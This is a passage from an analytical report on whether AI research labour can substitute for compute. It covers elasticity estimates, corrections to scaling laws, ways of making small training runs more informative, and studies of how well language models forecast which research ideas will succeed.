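Before this study, people arguing about compute bottlenecks relied mostly on an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which Erdil and Barnett took from research on US manufacturing. The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval produced that estimate, which measures how easily factories substitute between capital and labor. Their later work put the US figure between 0.5 and 0.7, according to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper about AI and jobs in developing economies.

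This estimate has a better basis than the one for AI labs because there are far more factories than frontier AI companies, but it may not apply to chips. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cautions that the estimate concerns traditional capital, and other research suggests that computers are different. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian used data from a panel of European countries and found that traditional capital complements labor, whereas information technology and intellectual property together substitute for it.

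This is a reason to distrust the 0.7, but it doesn't show that σ is above 1 in AI research. A company that buys computers to do its bookkeeping needs fewer bookkeepers, but the chips a lab uses for experiments test researchers' ideas rather than do their work. Jerbashian's result seems more relevant to inference compute, which runs AI systems that can take over a researcher's tasks.

### Figures since 2025

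The most recent paper to use a σ for AI research is Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), which sets σ to 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Both the value and the top of the range come from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy. Similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, but they draw on estimates for capital and labor in the wider economy, so they aren't new evidence about AI labs.

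Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations and found that uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion happens, compared with 45% for the pace of efficiency gains. In this model, σ measures how well progress on one research task makes up for a lack of progress on another, and how well AI researchers replace human ones. The model leaves out experiment compute, and no simulation uses a σ above 1, so we can't conclude from the 2% figure that σ hardly matters.

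In 2025, Ho and Whitfill assumed that σ is 1 rather than estimating it, so they needed only the weight on compute. They guessed that compute made up between 59% and 75% of research spending, and so used a weight of about two thirds. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. These figures imply an r of just under 1. With compute fixed, r falls to 0.32, which is too low for progress to keep accelerating.

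The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact weight given to compute. Greenblatt uses 0.45, as does Tadepalli in an article on Anthropic, and the same growth rates then give 0.57, which is still too low. The conclusion depends more on the assumption about σ. If σ were above 1, the weight would eventually stop mattering, and an r close to 1 would put the lab near the threshold.

In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) guessed that research as a whole would go twice as fast once AI made each researcher about 3.5 times as productive. If σ = 1, this also implies a weight of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on compute, the same as Greenblatt's. But the guess fits σ = 0.71 equally well if the weight on compute is 0.39. The two versions differ noticeably only when labor is much more abundant. With 100 times the labor, research goes about 13 times as fast if σ = 1 and about 6 times as fast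 if σ = 0.71.

Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2026 and called Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the review, so this is also their own later judgment. Besides data quality, the main uncertainty they mention is whether the need for experiment compute grows with training compute, which is the assumption that differs between the two versions of the regression.

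### What σ implies for self-sustaining acceleration

Suppose AI systems can do all of a lab's research and its stock of chips is fixed. Whitfill and Wu work out when progress would keep accelerating. With r = λ/β as before, the conditions are:

| σ | Progress keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|
| above 1 | r > 1 |
| exactly 1 | r × (1 − γ) > 1 |
| below 1 | β < 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

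They consider the last condition implausible because, if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without help from AI.

Taken literally, these conditions give very different forecasts for a σ of 0.99 and a σ of 1.01, because they describe what happens after unlimited growth in labor. With equal weights and a σ of 0.99, the ceiling on research effort is 2^99 times today's level, which no lab would ever reach. A σ slightly below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration but allows a very long period of it.

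The table also leaves out Davidson's point that better algorithms let a lab run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. Commenters in the online discussion raised it too, and one doubted that efficiency in running experiments and efficiency in running AI researchers would improve at the same rate. Whitfill worked out what happens if they don't. If σ is below 1, the kind that improves more slowly holds research back, so both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, whereas only one has to if σ is above 1. When both improve fast enough, progress accelerates whatever σ is, and Whitfill said that this had changed his mind.

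The argument fails if only near-frontier experiments count. Whitfill and Wu suggested that a lab might get around this by stopping training larger models and continuing to experiment at a fixed level of capability, which would take less and less compute. It is unclear whether the lab could keep making useful discoveries that way.

A measurement of σ from one period might also not hold in the next. Whitfill noted that σ could fall as research grows, so progress might accelerate for a while and then fizzle. In Cunningham and colleagues' analysis, the condition for acceleration at a given moment doesn't include σ, and a low σ only makes the benefit from better models shrink faster as experiments become scarce.

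### Measuring σ directly

The best evidence would come from a randomized trial in which a lab gave some research teams more people, some more compute, and some both, then compared their progress. This would avoid the main flaw in the historical data, which is that wages, staff, chip prices and training runs all changed together. Cunningham and colleagues include such trials in their requests to AI companies but acknowledge that they are expensive. Whitfill and Wu say they plan to run some, and Ho and Whitfill had suggested randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers.

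A trial like this would have to use fairly small experiments, because no lab will assign $100 million runs at random. It would show how well labor replaces compute in small-scale research, but the skeptics' argument is about near-frontier experiments. Ho and Whitfill proposed a separate test for those larger experiments, checking how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, raw compute is closer to the right measure. Only an organization that can afford a frontier training run could extend the test to frontier scale.

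Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing the human teams with AI agents, which would cost less. A lab could give groups of agents different amounts of inference compute for thinking and different amounts of compute for experiments. It could also vary labor a hundredfold or more, which is the range that matters for the forecast and is impossible with people. But the result would apply only to the agents tested, so the lab would have to repeat the trial as its models improved. In METR's speedrun tests, agents mostly adjusted settings, and extra thinking may do little to reduce the number of experiments needed by agents that work this way.

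The cheapest proposal is to survey research managers. Cunningham and colleagues would ask them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. If the CES function is roughly right, the inputs are complements when the product of the first two answers is smaller than the third, and substitutes when it is larger.

Say a manager expects 1.3 times the progress from twice the researchers, 1.4 times from twice the compute, and 2 times from doubling both. Because 1.3 × 1.4 is 1.82, which is less than 2, σ is below 1. If the manager had said 1.5 instead of 1.3, the product would have been 2.1 and σ would have been above 1.

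Managers would have to be very accurate for this to work. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labor and the same compute, assuming equal weights and no loss from duplicated work.

| σ | Twice the labor | Ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 |

Doubling labor would multiply progress by 1.38 under the skeptics' σ of 0.71 and by 1.47 under the optimists' 2.58. Few managers could say whether doubling their team would bring 38% or 47% more progress. The two predictions would differ much more for ten times the labor, but managers have less experience with that case because labs have usually added chips at least as fast as people.

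## Theory, small runs and reanalysis as substitutes for large experiments

Published cases give some idea of how much compute careful thought can save. The best-documented ones date from 2020 to 2024, when people did nearly all the thinking and the models were tiny by current standards. But they include compute figures, which frontier labs seldom publish today.

### Theory that carries settings from small models to large ones

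Before training a model, a lab has to choose settings such as the learning rate, and a bad choice can ruin the run. Testing many combinations on a large model takes many large runs, so researchers often tuned a small model and copied its settings, but this was unreliable. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a simple network at widths from 256 to 8,192 units per layer and found that the best learning rate changed about tenfold across those widths. At the narrowest network's best learning rate, the widest network performed very badly or failed to train.

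Each unit in a network adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. If n signals are random, with an average of zero and a typical size of 1, their sum has a typical size of √n. Suppose a researcher multiplies the sum by a setting c and finds that 0.2 works best when n is 100. The typical result is then 2. At n = 10,000 the same c gives 20, so c must fall to 0.02 to keep the result at 2. If the researcher instead writes the multiplier as α/√n, α = 2 is best in both cases and can be tuned on the narrow network.

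Training makes the problem worse because it lines the weights up with each other, so the signals stop canceling. In the simplest example from *Tensor Programs V*, a network has one input x, n hidden units and one output, f(x) = (V·U)x, where U and V are lists of n weights. One training step adds θ times U to V, where θ is some number that depends on the data. The new output then contains the term

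θ × (U·U) × x.

U·U is a sum of n squares, each about 1 in size, so this term grows in proportion to the width. Dividing V's learning rate by n keeps the term about the same size at any width. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network wouldn't work, because other parts, such as the vectors that represent individual words, already change by the same amount at any width and would then barely learn.

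The maximal update parametrization gives each kind of layer its own rule for how its starting weights and learning rate depend on width, so that every layer changes by a similar amount in each training step. With Adam, a common training algorithm, a model ten times as wide uses a tenth of the learning rate in its hidden layers and the same learning rate in its input layer. The best overall learning rate then stays nearly constant as the model gets wider, so a lab can find it on a small model and use it for the large one.

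Yang and colleagues tested this on BERT-large, a Google language model from 2018 with 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, training each for a tenth as long as BERT-large. Together, the trials used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Trying the same combinations on BERT-large itself would have taken 256 full runs. BERT-large trained with the settings they found had a lower loss (prediction error) than with carefully tuned published settings. When they copied settings without the new rules, as is usually done, training failed.

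They also tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 using a model with 40 million parameters. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the main run, and the result was about as good as OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter version. The comparison with OpenAI's model is not entirely fair, because the new model also used a different form of attention and higher numerical precision, but the 7% figure doesn't depend on that comparison.

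The theory replaced fewer experiments than these numbers imply, because nobody would have trained BERT-large 256 times to tune it. The realistic alternative was a few large trials or a guess. Yang and colleagues compared both methods on a translation task with equal compute, which allowed 64 trials on a narrow model or 5 on the full one. The typical quality score was 35.3 after tuning on the narrow model and 35.0 after tuning on the full one. The main advantage of using the narrow model was reliability, since a quarter of the searches on the full model ended at 33.6 or below.

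The theory covers only width. The evidence that settings also carry over to deeper models and longer training, with some exceptions, comes from experiments. Settings that keep a model from memorizing its data don't carry over, because their best values depend on how much data there is. The theory also didn't explain why the best settings stop changing at a small width while the loss keeps improving. There is therefore no reason to expect that the answers to other questions, such as whether a new architecture will help, will also stop changing at a small scale.

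Better rules for choosing training settings make small tests of new ideas fairer. They reduce the number of good ideas that work on a small model but fail on a large one simply because the settings were wrong for the larger size.

Later researchers did the same job more empirically. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, and then Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, found the best settings for several small models and extended the trend to larger ones. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues tuned models with 5 to 108 million parameters and used the trend to choose settings for models with up to 901 million. The tuning took 2.04 × 10^20 operations. They calculated afterwards that a smaller search and a simple rule would have led to similar settings with 1.44 × 10^19 operations, about a fourteenth as many.

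### Small runs that gave the wrong rule

Training compute is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. With a fixed budget, a lab can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73. A lab with ten times the compute should then make its model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text.

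This rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise with over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They found that parameters (N) and training tokens (D) should grow equally fast, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. To check this, they used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

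Researchers needed larger runs to expose the mistake, which seems to support the skeptics. But in 2024 three groups reexamined the two studies, and two of the groups found important errors with little or no new training.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) examined a contradiction in the DeepMind paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, which had used three methods to estimate the best number of training tokens per parameter. Two methods supported the roughly 20 that Chinchilla used, but the third, a formula for the loss, implied about 70. The results of individual training runs weren't public, so Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of them from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart. They fitted the formula again and got about 20 tokens per parameter.

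The original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early, as one of the lead DeepMind researchers confirmed. The paper also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to distort part of the predicted loss by about 13%. One clue was the reported margins of error, which were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The corrected formula is

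loss = 1.817 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute each mistake could waste. A lab that used 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget would waste about 15% of its compute. Following Kaplan's rule wasted more. By this formula, a model with a better balance of size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was trained on 270 billion tokens, and the formula implies that about a third of the compute would have been enough to match its loss. This estimate may be less accurate than the one for Gopher because the formula comes from DeepMind's data.

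*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) explained most of the disagreement between the two rules by analysis. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the embedding parameters, which turn words into vectors, in N. This makes little difference for a large model, but a small model consists mostly of embeddings. In Pearce and Song's approximation, embeddings make up about 5% of a model with a billion other parameters and over 80% of one with a million.

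Pearce and Song rewrote the DeepMind formula to exclude embeddings and used it to simulate training at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had studied. A trend line through the simulated results had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They trained models only afterwards, to check this result. They used five sizes, the largest of which had 4.6 million parameters and took about a forty-millionth of Chinchilla's compute. The exponent in these runs was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

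Both reanalyses depended on hundreds of runs that somebody else had paid for. AI systems could likewise learn more from a lab's existing experiments by analyzing its logs, and they wouldn't have to recover the results from the colors in a chart.

### The same small runs with more care

Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result by experiment and then made one correction at a time. They trained over 900 models, none larger than 901 million parameters, with about as much compute as Kaplan and colleagues had used. The table shows how the exponent for model size changed on one of their two datasets.

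| Procedure | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate over each run | 0.57 |
| Tune settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(Kaplan's own uncorrected exponent was 0.88. The published 0.73 included an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text a model processes in each training step.)

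Warmup is the first part of a training run, when the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, and it was so long that some small models should have finished training before it ended. According to Porian and colleagues, the problem is visible in a chart in the 2020 paper, so a careful reader could have noticed it then.

The final result is good evidence that labor can make small runs more informative. Porian and colleagues fitted the trend using budgets of up to about 2.6 × 10^19 operations. When they extended it 23,000-fold, to Chinchilla's budget, it predicted the best model size to within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. Each version of the experiment with a fixed learning-rate schedule took 1.54 × 10^20 operations in total. Gopher's excess compute, by the corrected formula, was about 1,600 times that. Making small runs more informative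 in this way raises x, the extrapolation factor in Whitfill and Wu's formula for near-frontier experiments.

However, Porian and colleagues knew the right answer before they started. A researcher in 2020 who got a neat trend line with an exponent of 0.73 had no obvious reason to keep looking for errors. Porian and colleagues do suggest one warning sign that doesn't require hindsight. The loss followed a smooth curve that extrapolated well to a larger run only when the settings were well tuned.

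Analysis without new training runs also produced mixed results in this dispute. Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that Kaplan's mistake came mainly from the learning-rate schedule, but correcting the schedule moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Pearce and Song found the largest single cause by analysis but missed the warmup problem, which took training runs to find.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much the DeepMind rule depends on details of the original analysis, and found that its conclusions hold up well. But the rule has become less important. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but companies now often train smaller models on far more text because those models cost less to run. A more accurate rule would therefore save them less than it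 would have in 2021.

The DeepMind formula's predictions can deteriorate quickly outside the range of the data it was fitted to. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a new formula on several collections of training runs. On one selection of runs, the old formula's error was about four times as large for the most distant predictions as for sizes within the fitted range. The new formula's error only doubled, and its error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the old formula's. On a fuller set of the same runs, the two formulas did about equally well on the most distant predictions. A better formula can therefore replace some runs, but mainly when few runs are available.

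*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) is about the related problem that different curves can fit the same small runs about equally well. A lab can't always determine which curve is right through more analysis, and sometimes needs another, larger run.

### Stopping weak candidates early

Kaplan and colleagues also reported that the early part of a training curve roughly predicts the loss much later in the run. Early stopping relies on this, and successive halving applies it to a group of candidates. The lab starts them all, drops the worse half after a short time, lets the rest run twice as long, and repeats until one is left.

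Suppose a lab has 16 candidates and each full run takes 16 days on a cluster of chips. Testing every candidate in full takes 256 cluster-days. With successive halving, all 16 run for one day, 8 continue to day 2, 4 to day 4, 2 to day 8 and 1 to day 16. The total is 16 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 48 cluster-days, which is 81% less.

The procedure fails when the best candidate starts slowly. If it is in twelfth place after the first day, the lab drops it and never finds out how good it was. Waiting until day 4 for the first cut, then keeping 4 candidates until day 8 and 2 until day 16, takes 96 cluster-days, which is twice as much compute as the first schedule but still 62% less than testing every candidate in full. Researchers with time to study each curve could also rank the candidates by their projected results, and make an exception for one that is improving unusually fast.

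The loss partway through a training run can be misleading, because labs usually lower the learning rate toward the end, which reduces the loss. A model halfway through a long run therefore has a higher loss than the same model at the end of a run half as long. Hoffmann and colleagues criticized the 2020 study for treating losses from the middle of long runs as if they were the final losses of shorter runs.

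A constant learning rate avoids this problem because one run gives a fair result at every length. Porian and colleagues needed 1.54 × 10^20 operations for an experiment with a constant rate and 2.99 × 10^20 for one that lowered the rate separately for each length. Both experiments gave nearly the same rule for splitting compute. The constant rate produces worse models, so a lab would use it for comparisons but not for a model it plans to release.

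Labs can combine these savings. *Tensor Programs V* points out that a lab can use any efficient search method on the small model from which it copies settings. But labs also do something like successive halving with model size, as in the attention example. They test an idea on larger models only if it helps small ones, so they reject ideas that help only large models.

### Progress that depends on scale

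Such ideas may have produced most past progress. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of this gain. They removed improvements from a small modern model, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

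The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM in 2017. A small modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Most individual improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and together they gave less than the product of their separate effects, 21.7. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) brought the total gain to about 76-fold, which left a gap of about 290-fold.

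Gundlach and colleagues then trained each architecture at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. They extrapolated these trends to 2023 training budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Because the gains multiply, they used logarithms to calculate each source's share of the total.

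| Source of improvement | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at all sizes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain. Most of the others, including newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order, seem to help small and large models about equally. A small run would therefore have given roughly the right answer for most of the changes in this study, but it would have greatly understated the most important one.

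Even so, a small run would have favored the Transformer, since its 7.9-fold gain was already larger than any other gain measured. The change from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's was harder to detect because the two rules are about equally efficient at the model sizes Kaplan and colleagues studied and differ only at larger ones.

The 352-fold gain is uncertain because it extends a trend far beyond the models trained in the study and is sensitive to the slope. LSTMs might also look better if people had spent as many years tuning them at large sizes. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain the study set out to explain. The study ends in 2023, before most of the work on reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning. Only two changes depended on scale, and one of them corrected a mistake, so the study is weak evidence of how common such ideas are.

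### Testing the trend

Gundlach and colleagues warn that scale-dependent ideas may show only modest gains in small models, and that some could even make small models worse. They conclude that limits on compute would make such ideas harder to discover as well as to use. But their own experiment suggests a way around part of this problem. They detected the Transformer's growing advantage with models of fewer than 30 million parameters by comparing trends across sizes.

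Suppose change A makes training 1.5 times as efficient at every size. Change B makes it only 1.1 times as efficient in the smallest test, but this factor grows by half with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching 5.6 in a full-size test with 10,000 times the compute. A lab that runs only the smallest test would choose A. A second test with 100 times the compute of the smallest would show a factor of 2.5 for B and still 1.5 for A, while using 1% of the compute of a full-size test.

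The estimate of B's final gain would be imprecise. If the lab thought the gain grew by 40% or 60% with each tenfold increase instead of 50%, it would predict a 4.2-fold or 7.2-fold gain, and B comes out ahead in both cases. But the lab has to give B the second test despite its poor result in the first. It can't do that for all of its thousands of candidates, so someone has to judge which weak results justify another test.

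This approach doesn't help with methods that have no effect until a model reaches a certain size. An interviewee in Forethought's study gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as a likely example. Porian and colleagues note a similar limit in their own work, which predicts loss. Most of the abilities people care about don't appear in models this small, and predicting them from small runs was an open problem in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues note that most scaling laws for reinforcement learning, now a major part of training, remain unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how well labs extrapolate there.

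### Whether labs found what they were looking for

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress depended on scale, and their appendix explains why that could matter for a lab with a fixed stock of chips. Economists usually assume that capability depends on A × T, algorithmic efficiency times training compute, so better algorithms help at any T. At the opposite extreme, capability might be

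min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the lab gets more training compute. A million AI researchers could then invent excellent algorithms that the lab's chips were too few to use.

Their other interpretation is that labs found such algorithms because they were scaling up, and would look for ways to get more from small runs if chips became the limit. People have little reason to look for methods that need a thousand times more compute than anyone has, and they couldn't test them. If so, rapid progress on fixed hardware would still be possible, but in a different direction.

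This reply is plausible, but there is little evidence for it yet. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of progress brought only a 20-fold gain at about 10^16 operations, less than the improvement in hardware. Many university researchers worked with small models throughout that decade and had strong reason to make them more efficient. But the study mostly covers changes that became standard in large language models, so it would miss changes that help only small models. Testing the reply properly would require putting as much labor into improving small models as labs have put into large ones.

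### Which ideas become cheaper to test

Researchers save the most compute when they already know that a method works and need to find its best settings. They can tune on a small model that stays the same size as the target model grows, so the proportion saved increases with the size of the target. Labor then helps most with the largest runs, and compute-heavy ideas need that help to compete with ideas that need only small tests.

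Ideas whose benefits change smoothly with model size also become testable with less compute, as long as the lab runs a series of sizes and checks the trend for errors. Kaplan's rule shows that a neat trend can still be wrong, and Porian's work shows that more care can produce the right answer with the same compute. Reanalysis needs the least compute, but it can only answer questions that existing runs cover. New architectures and training methods are the hardest to evaluate without large experiments, especially if they don't improve small models.

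Every one of these cases still included a full-size run. Yang and colleagues trained the 6.7-billion-parameter model, and Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla. But a lab can sometimes use the run for its next released model as the final test, so it needs no near-frontier experiment beforehand.

Suppose, as in the attention example, that a near-frontier test costs $100 million and the final run costs $400 million. A new architecture would cut the cost of the final run by 30%, or $120 million, if it works, but would waste the whole run if it fails. At a 40% risk of failure, using it without the test has an expected loss of $88 million. Testing it first and adopting it only if it works has an expected loss of $28 million, counting only the savings on this one model, so the lab drops the idea. If theory and a careful series of small runs reduce the risk to 10%, using the architecture without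 the test has an expected gain of $68 million. If the 10% estimate is accurate, better analysis has made a compute-heavy idea worth pursuing.

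## How well AI systems judge ideas before testing them

Abundant AI labor saves compute only if the AI systems can tell, before a run starts, which ideas will probably fail. Nearly all tests of this skill involve small experiments, because someone has to run the experiments to check the forecasts.

### Forecasting which of two ideas works better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems could tell which of two competing methods from conference papers had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. A pair might be two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. The systems were given a description of each method without its results. The test set had 1,585 pairs, and at least one method in each pair came out after June 2024, when the training data of the study's main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended.

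GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well, even though both could look up earlier papers. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if the model contradicted itself. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule, so these models may have had some skill but little consistency, though Wen and colleagues call their results no better than guessing.

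Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, and its accuracy rose to 77%. The same training raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

The fine-tuned system also did better than 25 expert researchers on 45 harder pairs. Five experts judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the system. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the experts' accuracy to 60.0%, two pairs fewer than the system, but this favors the experts because the best ones were picked after the answers were known. People seem to be poor at this task too, so an AI system could save compute without being very accurate.

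The most realistic test used unpublished ideas. Researchers had already carried out 35 of them, spending an average of 103 hours on each, and 33 clearly did better or worse than an existing method. The system predicted 21 of those 33 results correctly, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the skill extends to new ideas.

A forecaster can also be biased toward ideas that need little training. Wen and colleagues checked 289 features that might mislead their system, including whether a method improves a model without much training. The system was right 80% of the time when the winning method had more of this feature than the losing one, and 71% of the time otherwise, so it leaned slightly toward such methods. The gap was smaller than the average across the features, but a lab that already favors these methods would add to its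 bias by relying on the system.

Forecasts are harder when both candidates come from the same AI agents. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired up 895 programs that agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks, making 18,438 comparisons. For each pair, a model read both programs and a description of the data, then predicted which program would score higher on test data. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50.8% for always choosing the more complex program.

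Even when agents ran the programs, the scores they measured on their own validation data identified the better program only 72.2% of the time. DeepSeek's forecasts beat chance by about half as much, and took seconds instead of hours.

Forecasting which ideas will work may not need a very large model. In tests of Alibaba's Qwen models, Zheng and colleagues found little improvement beyond 30 billion parameters. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models at predicting results from language-processing leaderboards. If so, a lab could run many forecasts on few chips. But the paper doesn't measure how much a lab would benefit from using such a model to choose ideas.

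### How many runs a forecast saves

Suppose a lab uses a forecaster as a filter and tests only the ideas that pass. The number of runs it needs for each success is

1 + (bad ideas per good idea) × (share of bad ideas that pass ÷ share of good ideas that pass).

If one idea in ten works, there are nine bad ideas for each good one. A filter that judges both kinds correctly 77% of the time passes 77% of the good ideas and 23% of the bad ones. A lab that tests only the ideas that pass needs 1 + 9 × (0.23 ÷ 0.77) = 3.7 runs per success, compared with 10 if it tests everything.

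| Filter's accuracy | Runs per success if 1 idea in 10 works | Runs per success if 1 in 100 works | Good ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 61.5% | 6.6 | 63 | 38.5% |
| 77% | 3.7 | 31 | 23% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 12 | 10% |

In this example, labor directly replaces compute. The 77% filter rejects some good ideas, so the lab has to think of 13 ideas per success instead of 10, but it saves more than six runs.

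With more labor, the lab can be stricter about which ideas it tests. If it tests only the ideas that the forecaster is most confident about, and these include 20% of the good ideas and 2% of the bad ones, it needs 50 ideas but only 1.9 runs per success. This works only if the forecaster is right more often when it is more confident, as Zheng and colleagues found their models were. A second forecast also helps, but much less if both forecasters make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model probably would.

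The published accuracy figures can't be used directly in this table because they come from choosing between two ideas. If one idea in ten works, 81% of random pairs contain two failures, so neither choice would succeed. A lab that picked one idea from each pair with 77% accuracy would need 6.7 runs per success. Perfect accuracy would reduce that to only 5.3. To get below that, the lab has to compare more than two ideas at a time.

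Zheng and colleagues tested how well models pick the best program from groups of up to five. With five programs, DeepSeek picked the best one 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. The researchers see the drop from its accuracy on pairs as a weakness, but picking from five is also harder. DeepSeek was 1.6 times as likely as a random choice to pick the best of five, compared with 1.2 times for pairs.

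In the earlier example of a lab with five candidates for one large test, the test was worth running only if the lab could pick the right candidate more than 40% of the time. With an accuracy of 31%, the lab would still spend its compute on small tests.

Rejecting a good idea does little harm when there are many similar ones. Rejecting a promising new architecture does more, because there may be no similar idea to replace it. A lab could look for such mistakes by testing a small random sample of rejected ideas, but even a small sample would be very expensive if the ideas need near-frontier experiments.

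### Proposals that look better than they turn out

Labs can also have people or AI systems rate proposals. In an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts who didn't know who had written each research idea rated an AI system's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. The system had generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, which is roughly how a lab might use abundant AI labor.

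In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers each ran the experiments for a randomly assigned idea, written by either a person or the AI system. Reviewers then scored the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports how much each average score changed between the proposal and the finished work.

| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
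|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 on average against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. A lab that ranked the proposals by their first scores would therefore have used most of its compute on AI ideas that turned out no better than the human ones, and possibly worse.

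The average score for human ideas stayed much the same, but the reviewers may still have misjudged which ideas would work, because overestimates of some could have canceled out underestimates of others.

The ideas were mostly new ways of prompting language models, which take a lot of labor to test but little compute. If reviewers also overrate proposals for large experiments, each mistake would waste much more compute. The study used an AI system from 2024, and newer ones may write more realistic proposals.

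### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Much of a researcher's judgment goes into smaller decisions, such as what to check after a surprising result. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, made such decisions better than the company's researchers 64% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did so 51% of the time.

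The comparison used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic selected 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction. It showed each model the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did.

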